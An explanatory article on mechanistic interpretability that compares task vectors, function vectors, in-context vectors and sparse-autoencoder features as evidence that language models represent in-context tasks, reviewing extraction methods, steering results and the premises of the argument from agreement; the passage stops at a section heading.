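# Agreement between extraction methods as evidence that language models represent in-context tasks

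## The claim that a model represents its task, and the argument from agreement

In-context learning (ICL) is a language model's ability to perform a task that it infers from examples or instructions in its prompt, with no change to its weights. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning* (Kharlapenko, Shabalin et al., 2025) uses a typical example, the prompt "hot → cold, big → small, fast →". A capable model continues it with "slow", even though the prompt never mentions opposites. Researchers call this a few-shot prompt because it gives a few worked examples before the new input. "fast →" alone is a zero-shot prompt, with no examples to indicate that the next word should be an antonym.

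Since 2023, several research groups have extracted vectors (ordered lists of numbers) from the internal activity of language models that seem to represent the task demonstrated in a prompt. Adding a vector for the antonym task to a model's internal state while it processes "fast →" can make it produce "slow" with no examples in the prompt. The groups used different procedures and got similar-looking results. This agreement may be evidence that models form an internal representation of the task, or it may arise because the procedures share prompts, positions in the prompt, rules for selecting the best vector and tests of success.

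### From the examples to the answer

A language model splits its text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or symbols. In the antonym prompt, each arrow is a token. The model turns every token into a vector and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In the standard design, described in the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026), each layer contains attention heads and a feed-forward block, or MLP. The attention heads bring information from other positions to the current one. The MLP transforms the vector at each position separately.

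Neither component overwrites what came before. Each adds its output to a running vector at every position, the residual stream, and the value of that vector after a given layer is the hidden state. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, write the update at the last token of the prompt as

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + mₗ + Σⱼ aₗⱼ

where hₗ is the hidden state after layer l, mₗ the output of that layer's MLP, and aₗⱼ the output of its jth attention head. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters that appears in much of this research, has 28 layers with 16 heads each. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final token into a probability for every possible next token.

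Researchers look at the hidden state at the last arrow because the model computes "slow" from it. The arrow is the same token whatever the task, so everything specific to "fast" and to opposites has to reach it through attention heads. Because the residual stream is a sum, researchers can isolate a single head's contribution or add a vector of their own.

None of this guarantees that the model forms a summary of the task, because attention heads in every layer can go back to the examples. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, point out that ICL could therefore be an arbitrary function of the examples and the new input together, including something like a nearest-neighbour method, which compares the input with stored cases without forming a rule. Researchers mostly use two kinds of intervention to test whether a compact task representation exists.

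Steering adds a vector v to the residual stream, changing the hidden state from h to h + αv, where the experimenter chooses the strength α. Patching replaces an activation with one from another run of the model, so it removes the original content at that point, whereas steering keeps it. *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026) describes the common diagnostic use of patching, in which researchers swap in an activation from a corrupted input and measure how much the prediction changes to locate the components that affect the output.

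### Four claims about an extracted vector

Harding notes in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* that machine-learning researchers often apply "representation" to any internal state of a network. In that sense, whether a model represents its task is not in dispute. But Hendel and colleagues evidently mean something more when they write that the task vector "essentially represents the mapping/rule" in the examples, as do Todd and colleagues when they write that function vectors "represent the task within a hidden state". They could be making at least four different claims, in roughly increasing order of strength.

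Todd and colleagues first tested whether adding a vector to a model's hidden states changes its behaviour. They ran GPT-J on a set of antonym prompts, averaged the hidden states at the last token, and added the average at layer 12 while the model processed zero-shot prompts. The model then produced the correct antonym 24.3% of the time. Their function vectors, which they build from selected attention heads, worked better. Over six tasks, these vectors raised GPT-J's zero-shot accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5%, counting only inputs that the model could already handle when given ten examples. The antonym test shows that the later layers produce antonyms more often when the averaged state is added. This is weaker than the paper's remark that the state "does encode the antonym task", because an effect on behaviour doesn't establish what the state contains.

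**The information claim: the vector carries information that distinguishes tasks.** Someone who had only the vectors could tell which came from antonym prompts and which from translation prompts. Harding gives the general idea a precise form with mutual information,

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where, for present purposes, Z is the task and h the vector. H(Z) measures the uncertainty about the task before one sees the vector, and H(Z | h) what remains afterwards. In practice researchers train a probe, a small classifier, to predict the task from the vector, and check it on vectors it has not seen. Hendel and colleagues used a more informal check. They generated 50 task vectors for each task from different examples and plotted them in two dimensions, where the vectors formed a separate cluster for each task.

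Information of this kind may be incidental. Prompts about capitals are full of country names and antonym prompts are full of adjectives, so vectors that recorded only the subject matter would also form clusters. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) describes the same problem in probes that Levinstein and Herrmann trained to separate true from false statements using a LLaMA model's activations. The probes' accuracy fell sharply on negated versions of the statements, in some cases to below chance, probably because the probes had picked up something that correlated with truth in the training set.

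The information claim and the steering claim need different tests, so the first is not simply a stronger version of the second. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) steered six models on 12 tasks with vectors made by subtracting average zero-shot activations from average few-shot ones. Nadaf also tried to read the correct answer from the hidden states of unsteered zero-shot runs by applying the model's own output step at intermediate layers. In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, steering passed a 10% accuracy threshold but the reading failed it at every layer; the reverse happened in 3. A more flexible, nonlinear probe recovered the answer in 5 of those 10 cases. Because Nadaf was looking for the *answer* rather than the identity of the task, the result does not show that task information was missing. It does show that successful steering is a poor guide to what someone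 can read from the activations.

The rule claim is that the vector encodes the input-output rule, independently of the prompt's wording. Most readers would take "represents the task" to mean this. A vector for antonyms should stand for the same mapping whether the examples use arrows, colons or full questions. It should also apply to words that were not among the examples, and do more than push the model towards words that often appear as answers. Todd and colleagues found that adding the antonym function vector to GPT-J while it completed the phrase *The word "x", means* raised accuracy from 1.5% to 55.2%. This is evidence that the vector works in a sentence unlike the examples it came from, but it leaves open whether examples written as sentences would have yielded the same vector.

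**The use claim is that the model itself relies on the vector when it solves the task.** A state can carry information that plays no part in the behaviour. Yetman gives the example of a map of Toronto, which carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, although no one uses that information to navigate. Harding proposes testing for use by reducing the hidden state's information about the property, leaving the state otherwise unchanged, and checking whether performance gets worse.

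In the early experiment closest to such a test, Hendel and colleagues gave the model examples of one task and patched in the task vector of another that takes the same inputs. When the examples asked for the last item of a list and the vector was for the first item, the model gave the first item 78% of the time. Without the patch, it had given the last item 95% of the time. When the examples showed the past tense and the vector was for the gerund, the model produced the gerund 95% of the time. Hendel and colleagues conclude that the model mainly relies on the vector and largely disregards the examples, even though later layers could still attend to them.

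This goes well beyond steering a zero-shot prompt. But the patch replaced the entire hidden state at the last arrow, so the experiment shows only that something in that state determines which task the model performs, not that a distinct task component does. This is why Harding asks that the rest of the state stay unchanged. Removal can also mislead. Yetman notes that if the model has a second route to the answer, removing the first may change nothing, even though the model was using it.

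Philosophers disagree about whether these claims are sufficient for representation. Harding adds that a representation must be able to misrepresent. For example, a model might answer "fast →" with "quick" because its internal state wrongly represents the synonym task. Yetman drops this condition because an inaccurate representation can still lead to success. A driver who stays on the highways can do well with a map that is wrong about all the other streets. The disagreement matters little for the experiments on task vectors, since both accounts rely on information and use.

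### How the argument from agreement arose, and its premises

The argument comes from how the 2023 papers described one another. Todd and colleagues wrote that Hendel's group had "independently observed" a "cousin" of function vectors in concurrent work. Hendel and colleagues wrote that a different concurrent paper, by Merullo and colleagues, reported a similar phenomenon, and they called the two sets of findings complementary.

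Later papers repeated the description and widened it. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, list function vectors and in-context vectors as works concurrent with the task vector, and *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) still groups the three in this way. *Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts* (2025) repeats the phrase "independently observed". Kharlapenko and colleagues write that the two 2023 groups "independently discovered" task vectors, and they treat "task vector" and "function vector" as two names for the same thing. They also present their own findings, made with a different kind of tool, as in line with the earlier work. By this point, a remark about whether researchers knew of each other's work has started to read as a claim about evidence.

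The inference usually stays implicit. Spelled out, it runs as follows:

1. Several methods each find a task representation. The task vector is the hidden state at the final token, at one chosen layer, of a few-shot prompt. The function vector is a sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads. The in-context vector is the main direction among activation differences computed from the examples. Sparse-autoencoder features come from a separate network that rebuilds activations out of a small number of active parts.
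2. The methods are independent.
3. Their results agree.
4. Agreement between independent methods would be unlikely unless the representation were real.

Therefore, the model probably represents the task.

Premise 1, taken literally, assumes the conclusion, because a method can find a task representation only if there is one. To avoid this circularity, the premise should be only that each method yields a vector or feature that passes the method's own test, most often a steering test. Premise 2 must refer to independent methods, not just independent research groups, because groups that work separately can still make the same mistake. Premise 3 needs to specify whether the match must be in the direction of the vectors, the behaviour they cause, or the parts of the model they come from.

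Premise 4 requires agreement to be much more likely if the model has a task representation than if it does not. How likely agreement is without a task representation depends on what else could make the results agree. A shared confound is anything in the experimental set-up, other than a task representation, that would make several methods give the same positive result. For example, if every method takes its vector from the last arrow of the same prompts and keeps whichever layer steers best, that common procedure could be a shared confound.

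Even if all four premises hold, how much the conclusion supports depends on what the methods agree about. The argument adds little to the steering claim, because each group can establish that claim for its own vectors by adding them and counting correct answers. Agreement could add real support to the information claim, because if vectors from quite different procedures sort tasks in the same way, a quirk of one procedure is a less plausible explanation. The argument is most naturally used to support the rule claim, but it can do so only if the methods together use prompts of different forms. If every prompt had arrows, vectors that encoded "antonym after an arrow" would agree just as well as vectors that encoded "antonym".

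The claim that the model uses a task representation is the hardest to support with agreement between extraction methods. Even if many methods produce vectors that steer the model, those results show only how it responds to a vector added from outside. Agreement is evidence about use only if the agreeing results include interventions on the model's own activations while it works from examples.

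## How task vectors, function vectors and in-context vectors are extracted

Task vectors, function vectors and in-context vectors all date from 2023. Hendel and colleagues worked with GPT-J, Pythia and the original LLaMA models, and Todd and colleagues with GPT-J, GPT-NeoX and Llama 2. Far more capable models have since replaced all of these, so the 2023 scores are for an early generation of models. Researchers still apply the extraction procedures to newer models, though often with changes that alter what the resulting vector contains.

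### Task vectors

Hendel and colleagues started from a hypothesis about how a model divides up the work of ICL. Let S be the examples in the prompt, x the new input (the query), and T([S, x]) the model's answer. They proposed that

T([S, x]) = f(x; A(S))

where A turns the examples into a vector θ, the task vector, and f applies θ to the query without going back to the examples. A simple way for a transformer to do this would be to compute θ at the last arrow during its first L layers and to apply it in the remaining layers.

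In an ordinary run, nothing enforces this division. The early layers can mix the query into the state at the arrow, and the later layers can still attend to the examples. The extraction procedure blocks both routes. For the antonym task it works as follows:

1. Give the model some examples followed by a dummy query, such as "hot → cold, big → small, early →".
2. Record the hidden state at the last arrow after layer L. This is θ.
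3. Run the model on "fast →" alone and, at layer L, replace the hidden state at the arrow with θ.
4. Let the remaining layers finish, and check whether the model answers "slow".

θ contains no information about "fast" because it comes from a prompt that ended in the dummy query "early". The later layers can't attend to the examples because the zero-shot prompt doesn't include them. The model can therefore answer "slow" only if its later layers get "fast" from the neighbouring position and combine it with whatever information θ contains. Hendel and colleagues also tried blocking attention to the query instead of using a dummy, but this performed poorly.

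The procedure does not specify which layer to use. Hendel and colleagues tried different layers L and kept the one with the best accuracy on a development set, a group of inputs reserved for such decisions. Accuracy peaked at a similar intermediate layer in every model, even though the models differed in size and depth. This fits their hypothesis. The arrow's state probably contains little information from the examples at a very early layer, and at a very late one it may already contain the answer to the dummy query, which here would be "late".

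"In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors" tested seven models on 18 tasks covering letters and lists, translation, grammar and factual knowledge, all with single-token answers. Runs patched with a task vector kept around 80–90% of the accuracy that the models reached with examples in the prompt, while the zero-shot baseline reached only 10–20%.

Individual results varied a lot around these averages. GPT-J converted letters to lower case perfectly with examples but only 46% of the time with the task vector. The smallest Pythia model's accuracy at translating English to Spanish fell from 76% with examples to 26% with the vector. But GPT-J was better at naming the next letter of the alphabet with the vector (100%) than with examples (86%).

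Antonyms are unusual because the models did fairly well without examples. Given only an adjective and an arrow, the seven models produced the listed antonym 19–43% of the time. Patching in the task vector raised this to 68–76%, close to the 70–82% they achieved with examples. The vector therefore gave most of the improvement that examples give, but that improvement was smaller than for most other tasks.

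Hendel and colleagues also patched task vectors into prompts with conflicting examples, because patching a zero-shot run cannot show what a model does when it has examples. Besides the list and verb tests, they ran a third test with examples of "next letter" and a vector for "upper case". The model produced the upper-case letter 77% of the time. Without the patch, it gave the next letter 92% of the time.

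Hendel and colleagues report only the accuracy on the injected task. The remaining answers, 23% in the letter test and 22% in the list test, could be ordinary errors or correct answers to the task in the examples. If most were correct answers to the examples' task, the examples would still have had some influence, and the conclusion that the model largely disregards them would need weakening. Hendel and colleagues suggest that the presence of the examples may account for part of the shortfall.

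### Function vectors

A task vector is a complete hidden state, so it includes everything the model has added at the arrow up to that layer. Todd and colleagues wanted something more selective, so they considered only GPT-J's 448 attention heads and ranked them by how much each one helps the model perform tasks from examples.

Their prompts have the form "Q: hot" and "A: cold" on successive lines, so the final token is the colon after the last "A". For each head, they averaged the output at this colon over 100 antonym prompts of ten examples each:

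āₗⱼ(t) = (1/|Pₜ|) Σ aₗⱼ(p), summed over the prompts p in Pₜ

Here t is the task, Pₜ is the set of prompts for it, and aₗⱼ(p) is the output of head j in layer l on prompt p. They kept only prompts for which the model ranked the correct answer highest, so the averages come from successful ICL. Because each prompt has its own query, averaging should also cancel out much of what is specific to any one prompt. Hendel's dummy query serves a similar purpose.

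The next step uses corrupted prompts. Todd and colleagues shuffled the answers among the examples, so that "hot" might go with "small" and "big" with "cold". The format and the words stay the same, but the pairs no longer have a consistent relationship, and the model becomes less likely to answer "fast" with "slow". They then replaced the output of one head with its average from the intact prompts and measured how far the probability of the correct answer recovered. This is the head's causal indirect effect (CIE) on that prompt:

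CIE(aₗⱼ | p̃) = Pr(y | p̃, aₗⱼ := āₗⱼ(t)) − Pr(y | p̃)

where p̃ is the shuffled prompt and y the correct answer. To take invented figures, suppose that the model gives "slow" a probability of 10% on a shuffled prompt, and 16% once one head has its usual output back. The head's effect on this prompt is then 0.06.

The average indirect effect (AIE) is the mean of these values over prompts and tasks:

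AIE(aₗⱼ) = (1/|𝒯|) Σₜ (1/|P̃ₜ|) Σ CIE(aₗⱼ | p̃)

where 𝒯 is the set of tasks and P̃ₜ the set of shuffled prompts for task t, over which the inner sum runs. For GPT-J, Todd and colleagues used 25 shuffled prompts for each of 18 tasks (not the same 18 as Hendel's). Testing 448 heads one at a time on 450 prompts comes to about 200,000 patched runs.

They took the ten heads with the highest AIE, called this set 𝒜, and defined the function vector as the sum of their average outputs:

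vₜ = Σ āₗⱼ(t), summed over the heads in 𝒜

Every task uses the same ten heads, and only their averages change. The antonym vector therefore draws on heads that ranked highly partly because of their effect on other tasks. Todd and colleagues chose ten because accuracy levelled off around that number for most tasks in GPT-J. They used 20 heads for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 100 for the 70-billion-parameter version. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2025) instead uses 100 heads for the 7-billion-parameter model and for each of three Llama 3 models that the original study did not cover.

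Todd and colleagues applied the vector by adding it, unscaled, to the hidden state at the final token, about a third of the way through the network (layer 9 in GPT-J). The ten heads are in several different layers, but their sum is added at a single layer. They justify this by noting that all heads write into the same residual stream, and that other researchers have swapped adjacent layers of a transformer with little effect. Adding the vector near the end of the network does almost nothing, so they conclude that it triggers a computation in the middle layers and does not contain the finished answer.

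With the antonym vector, GPT-J answered 48.2% of zero-shot queries correctly. Accuracy on the other five tasks in Todd and colleagues' main set ranged from 19.7% for the past tense to 83.2% for capital cities. In the largest Llama 2, average accuracy on the six tasks rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These percentages again count only queries the model could answer with ten examples, though they found little change when they included the rest.

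The vector also works on shuffled prompts, raising GPT-J's accuracy from 39.1% to 90.8%. The 39.1% baseline shows that shuffling leaves some information about the task. The answers to a translation task are still French words, for example, and a model can infer some tasks from the answers alone. The AIE therefore measures how well a head restores the information that shuffling removes, and a head that carried only information still present in the shuffled prompt might score poorly.

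### Disputes about which heads to use

The method assumes that a small set of heads carries the task. Brumley, Kwon and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks*, examined this assumption with the chat version of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. For each task, they added up the average effects of the 20 most influential heads. The total was high for capital cities, where function vectors steered well, and low for detoxification (rewriting a toxic sentence politely), where they steered badly. Across all their tasks, the total correlated strongly with how well the function vector steered.

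Brumley and colleagues take this as a sign that attention heads alone do not mediate some tasks. A low total could also result from the measure itself, because the CIE tracks the probability of one answer. That suits a question about a capital city but not a request to rewrite a sentence, which has many correct answers.

Saglam, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning*, object instead that the method gives ten heads equal weight and ignores all the others. Their alternative builds a separate vector for each layer as a weighted sum of that layer's head outputs, and learns the weights by gradient descent. On zero-shot antonyms in GPT-J, it scored 53.5%, compared with 35.2% for the function vector. They say the learned weights approximate those the model implicitly uses. But training adjusts the weights to make correct answers more likely, so we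 should expect a higher score whether or not the model combines its heads in this way.

A third group has replaced the selection step. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) takes a head's average contribution at the final colon of the task prompts and subtracts its average contribution at colons in a large body of text. This method needs no shuffled prompts and only one run per prompt. The resulting vector differs from Todd's because Todd's averages include whatever a head usually contributes at a colon, regardless of the task.

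### In-context vectors

Liu, Ye, Xing and Zou introduced in-context vectors in a 2023 paper of that name, aiming to make in-context learning more effective and easier to control. Their examples included detoxifying and reformatting text. Brumley and colleagues call this a "top-down" method. It compares the model's overall activity on contrasting texts without trying to find the components responsible, whereas function vectors are built "bottom-up" from individual attention heads.

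For antonyms, Brumley and colleagues built pairs of short texts. One text in each pair gives a query with an irrelevant answer, such as "Q: fast" followed by "A:" and a random string of one to five words. The other gives the same query with the correct answer, "slow". If hᵢ⁻ and hᵢ⁺ are the model's activations on the two texts of pair i, the difference is

dᵢ = hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻

and the in-context vector is the first principal component of these differences. In its simplest form, this is the direction of length 1 that lines up best with all k of them together:

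v = the unit vector that maximises Σ (v · dᵢ)², summed over the k pairs

If every difference were the same shift plus some noise, v would point along that shift. Principal component analysis (PCA) normally begins by subtracting the average of the data, which removes the shared shift from the differences. Then v describes how the pairs differ from one another, unless one adds the average back. PCA also doesn't determine the sign of v, although v and −v would steer the model in opposite directions.

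Later accounts differ slightly on how Liu and colleagues' method handles layers. According to *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025), Liu and colleagues joined the hidden states from all layers into one long vector before applying PCA. Saglam and colleagues say the method computes a distinct vector for each layer. Both can be right if the long vector is cut into one piece per layer. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* reports close to random performance with the joined version in its own experiments, and it used the principal direction at a single token instead.

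The resulting vectors then go in everywhere. At each layer l and each token position i, the hidden state becomes

hₗᵢ′ = hₗᵢ + λvₗ

where λ sets the strength. Saglam and colleagues used 0.1 for language tasks. Brumley and colleagues tried several strengths and numbers of pairs for each task and kept the best. They did not vary the strength of the function vectors, because their attempts to do so produced incoherent text.

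Unlike the prompts for task vectors and function vectors, the antonym pairs contain the answer, and each pair has only one query. The model therefore never has to infer a task from several examples and then produce a word of its own. The vector reflects the contrast between "slow" and a random string as answers to "fast", and antonymy is only part of that contrast. "Slow" is also a single common word that makes sense in that position, so part of the vector may encode only that a fitting answer follows.

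The in-context vector's effect depends heavily on how researchers build the pairs. When Brumley and colleagues used the original format for a capitalisation task, the vector did not help, with accuracy at 25.9% against a baseline of 28.8%. Question-and-answer pairs raised accuracy to 66.5%, while the function vector reached 97.1%. On detoxification and on turning negative reviews positive, the question-and-answer pairs changed the output strongly but could make the text break down into repetition, so the main results for these tasks use the original format.

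In-context vectors do best on the kind of task Liu and colleagues intended them for. With question-and-answer pairs, 86.5% of continuations of negative reviews were positive when steered with an in-context vector, compared with 15.4% with a function vector and 23.8% without steering. These percentages count only text that was fluent enough to grade. But function vectors did better on antonyms, synonyms, capitalisation and capital cities in every setting that Brumley and colleagues tried.

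### Adding a vector and replacing a state

The methods also intervene in different ways, which makes their scores hard to compare. Hendel's procedure replaces the model's activation at a single position, and Todd's adds a vector to it. The in-context vector method makes a small change to the activations at every position in every layer.

Brumley and colleagues tested how much the injection site matters. In-context vectors became weaker when injected into only a few middle layers. Function vectors became worse at tasks such as antonyms when added to several layers at once, but better at detoxification and changing sentiment. Each method's standard injection therefore favours the tasks its inventors tested it on, so a comparison of the methods in their standard forms is partly a comparison of injection sites.

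*Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* gives another example. It ran both Hendel's and Todd's procedures on GPT-J and on Qwen3-4B, a more recent model. Task vectors tended to work better than function vectors at later layers. The paper offers two explanations. The complete hidden state may contain more abstract information about the task than a few heads do. Or replacing the state may let a task vector overwrite what earlier layers computed, which addition cannot do. The experiment changed both the vector and the form of injection, so its results don't show which explanation is right. One could test this by adding the task vector at those layers instead of patching it in.

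Saglam and colleagues compared all three methods on the same antonym data, using GPT-J with no examples in the prompt. Without a vector, the model was right 2.3% of the time. Accuracy rose to 29.6% with the task vector, 35.2% with the function vector and 46.4% with the in-context vector, each with a margin of error of about six points. Brumley and colleagues found the opposite order for the function and in-context vectors on antonyms in Llama 2. Saglam and colleagues suggest that the in-context vector benefits from having a separate vector for each layer. But they wrote their own implementation of that method, and the two studies used different models, so the ranking remains unsettled.

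The scores for a single method vary nearly as much between papers. Todd and colleagues report 48.2% for the antonym function vector in GPT-J, while Saglam and colleagues report 35.2%. Most of this gap probably comes from the choice of queries. Saglam and colleagues counted all queries, but GPT-J can solve only about 64.5% of antonym queries with ten examples, according to *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*. If the function vector solves 48.2% of those, it solves at least 31% of all queries.

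The discrepancy is larger for the task vector, which scored 68% for GPT-J in Hendel's experiments and 29.6% in Saglam's. The baselines without the vector were also far apart, at 43% and 2.3%. Hendel and colleagues used a list of adjectives and arrow prompts, on which GPT-J often produced the antonym unaided. A task vector's score on antonyms therefore means little without the baseline, the word list and the prompt format.

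### One name for several vectors

The names are also confusing, because later papers use them for vectors obtained in quite different ways. Ilharco and colleagues had used "task vector" for a direction in a model's weight space. Hendel and colleagues borrowed the term and acknowledged that they were giving it a second meaning.

The meaning of "function vector" has shifted further. Nadaf uses the term for the difference between average few-shot and zero-shot activations, taken at the final token from 15 inputs of each kind, without selecting attention heads. Nadaf also tried strengths from 0.5 to 5 and reported the best accuracy over all strengths and layers, whereas Todd and colleagues added their vectors at full strength and, in their main tests, at a fixed depth. The finding that steering can succeed where the answer is unreadable therefore applies to differences of averages, and it is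 not known whether it also holds for sums of selected heads' outputs.

*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026), which presents a tool for exploring how models work, uses the term for something even less closely related. Its function vectors are average activations at the final token of the last layer, taken from prompts that contain instructions, such as requests for a summary. The tool compares a user's prompt with these averages and does not use them to steer the model. Todd and colleagues found that their own vectors, which serve a different purpose, had almost no effect when added near the end of the network.

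Other papers adapt these methods by changing how much they average. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) selects heads in much the same way as Todd and colleagues but computes a separate function vector for each prompt. *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2024) cites Hendel's definition of the task vector but averages the state at the final token over many prompts with 60 examples each. It still patches the vector in and picks the layer by accuracy, but the vector is closer to the averaged hidden state that Todd and colleagues compared with their function vectors.

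Some papers use one name for several types of vector. Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026), in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, call Todd's function vectors, Hendel's task vectors and two later types of vector "task vectors". *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* instead calls both Hendel's and Todd's vectors "function vectors".

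Using the name "task vector" for vectors extracted in different ways can hide large differences between them. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) compares a task vector extracted by Hendel's definition with a "shot vector", its name for the average difference between few-shot and zero-shot hidden states. The two were nearly orthogonal, meaning that they pointed in almost unrelated directions. The comparison comes from an unusual task, in which the model tracks a walk on a graph. The difference in position may also account for some of the angle, since the shot vector comes from the steps of the walk and the task vector from the token just before the answer.

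The table describes the three original procedures. The details for function vectors are from GPT-J, and those for in-context vectors are from the later accounts.

| Method | What researchers read | Where | How they select it | How they inject it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task vector (Hendel and colleagues) | The complete hidden state, from a few-shot prompt with a dummy query | Final token, one layer | The layer with the best accuracy on a development set | Replaces the hidden state at the same layer, at the final token |
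| Function vector (Todd and colleagues) | Average outputs of ten attention heads over 100 few-shot prompts | Final token, several layers | The heads with the highest AIE on shuffled prompts | Added at the final token, in one layer about a third of the way through |
| In-context vector (Liu and colleagues, as described by Brumley and colleagues and Saglam and colleagues) | Differences between activations on paired texts | All layers | The first principal component of the differences | Added at every token and every layer, with adjustable strength |

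## How sparse-autoencoder task features are found

Task vectors, function vectors and in-context vectors all come from texts that researchers wrote to demonstrate a task. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rebuilds activations from a small number of parts called features, learns from a language model's activations on ordinary text, without task labels. A feature that meant "the opposite comes next" would therefore seem to be separate evidence that the model represents the task. Kharlapenko and colleagues found features of this kind in Google's Gemma models, but they used task vectors to find them.

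### What an SAE learns

An SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder converts a hidden state x into a much longer list of numbers f, one for each feature, and the decoder tries to rebuild x from that list:

f = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

E and D are matrices, b and c are constant vectors (the biases), and σ sets every negative number to zero. Some SAEs also set small positive numbers to zero. Each column of D is a direction in the residual stream, so the rebuilt state x̂ is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by its activation, plus the constant c. In a standard version, training adjusts E, D, b and c to minimise

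‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the error in the rebuilt state. The second is the sum of the activations, weighted by λ. Without this sparsity penalty, the SAE could represent every state using thousands of weakly active features. The penalty keeps all but a few features inactive on any one token, and the texts that activate a feature most strongly often have something recognisable in common.

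Kharlapenko and colleagues trained SAEs on all 18 layers of Gemma 1 2B, using 150 million tokens of web text. For the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, they used the publicly released SAEs from *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024).

The features an SAE learns depend partly on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across runs. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an SAE's features as a useful way to divide up activations, not as a complete list of what the model uses. So an antonym feature in one SAE is weak evidence that the model itself has a separate antonym component.

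### Why a task vector can't go straight through the encoder

Kharlapenko and colleagues studied 23 tasks, 20 of them from Todd's dataset. For each task, they averaged the hidden states at the arrows over 16 prompts with 16 examples each. In Gemma 1 2B they used layer 12, one of the middle layers where steering worked best. They call this average a task vector, although Hendel and colleagues used single prompts and patching instead of averaging and adding.

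Feeding a task vector to the encoder, the obvious way to find its features, gave poor results in Gemma 1 2B. More than ten features were active on average, most of them irrelevant to the task, and the rebuilt vector steered the model noticeably worse than the original. *Extracting SAE task features for in-context learning*, the group's earlier account of the work, reports worse results in Phi-3, a 3.8-billion-parameter model. About 100 features were active per task vector, and rebuilding the vector for English-to-Spanish translation almost completely destroyed its effect.

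According to Kharlapenko and colleagues, part of the problem is that the SAE was trained on individual hidden states, and an average over many prompts doesn't resemble any of them. Each arrow follows a different word, so the average probably contains faint traces of many words and contexts.

Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, found a more basic problem with vectors made by subtraction. They compared the SAE features of a corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) vector in Gemma 2 2B with those of a zero vector. Four of the five strongest features were the same, and the top one had an activation of 95.04 for the corrigibility vector and 89.06 for the zero vector. Ordinary hidden states share a large component regardless of the text, and the encoder's bias offsets it. Subtracting one set of activations from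 another removes this component, but the encoder still applies its bias, which then activates features by itself.

An SAE also can't represent a vector as containing *less* of something, because its activations can't be negative. Of the features that were active on the corrigibility prompts, 51.2% were more active on the negative examples, so they should count negatively in the vector. The SAE either leaves out such features or activates others that point in the opposite direction.

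Mayne and colleagues suggest that these two problems may explain the poor results with task vectors. The bias problem probably matters less here than for corrigibility, because Kharlapenko's averages involve no subtraction and so should keep the common component. It should be more serious for function vectors, which leave out most of the residual stream, and for in-context vectors, which are computed from differences. This is one reason researchers can't compare the methods just by running all their vectors through the same SAE.

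Kharlapenko and colleagues also tried a method that ignores the encoder and searches for a few feature directions that add up to the task vector. This failed too. The search picks the largest components first, and in Phi-3 these were sometimes "dense" features, which are active on a large share of all text.

### Task vector cleaning

Their solution was to stop asking which features best rebuild the task vector and ask which ones make it work. The procedure, task vector cleaning, goes as follows:

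1. Pass the task vector through the encoder and keep the resulting list of activations, θ, as a starting point.
2. Use the decoder to turn θ back into a vector.
3. Add this vector at the arrow in 24 zero-shot prompts, such as "fast →", and measure how much probability the model gives to the correct answers.
4. Adjust θ slightly to make the correct answers more likely and the list shorter.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the number of active features has stopped changing for 50 rounds.

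The quantity that step 4 reduces is

L(θ) = L_NLL(θ) + λ‖θ‖₁

where L_NLL is the negative log-likelihood, the average of −log Pr(correct answer), and the second term is an L1 penalty like the one used to train the SAE. For Gemma 1 2B this takes 100–200 rounds, or about 40 seconds. Kharlapenko and colleagues then evaluated the result on 24 further word pairs.

Across Gemma 1 2B, Phi-3 and the two Gemma 2 models, cleaning removed 50–80% of the active features while keeping the vector's effect on the loss. At layer 12 of Gemma 1 2B, it left 5–15 features for most tasks.

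L(θ) does not require the cleaned vector to stay close to the original task vector. The procedure starts from the task vector but can move towards any combination of a few features that produces correct answers. Cleaned vectors often steered better than the originals, and in Phi-3 they worked at much earlier layers. When the vectors were taken from the output words of the examples instead of the arrows, the originals usually failed to steer, while the cleaned ones often succeeded. Cleaning therefore does more than remove noise, and cleaned vectors steer well partly because the procedure trains them to steer.

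The cleaning procedure does depend on what is in the task vector, since it failed when it started from random activations. The group also cleaned a task vector at layer 4 of Phi-3, added it at that layer, and looked at its effects at layer 18. Of the 25 strongest features at layer 18, 15 were also among the 25 strongest in the ordinary layer-18 task vector. The group takes this as a sign that cleaning exploits the model's own way of forming task vectors, though some of the shared features may be dense ones that appear in almost any text. The group also rates the method's faithfulness to the original vector as low, and proposes a stricter test in which researchers would pick the interpretable features by hand and tune only their weights.

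### Task-execution features

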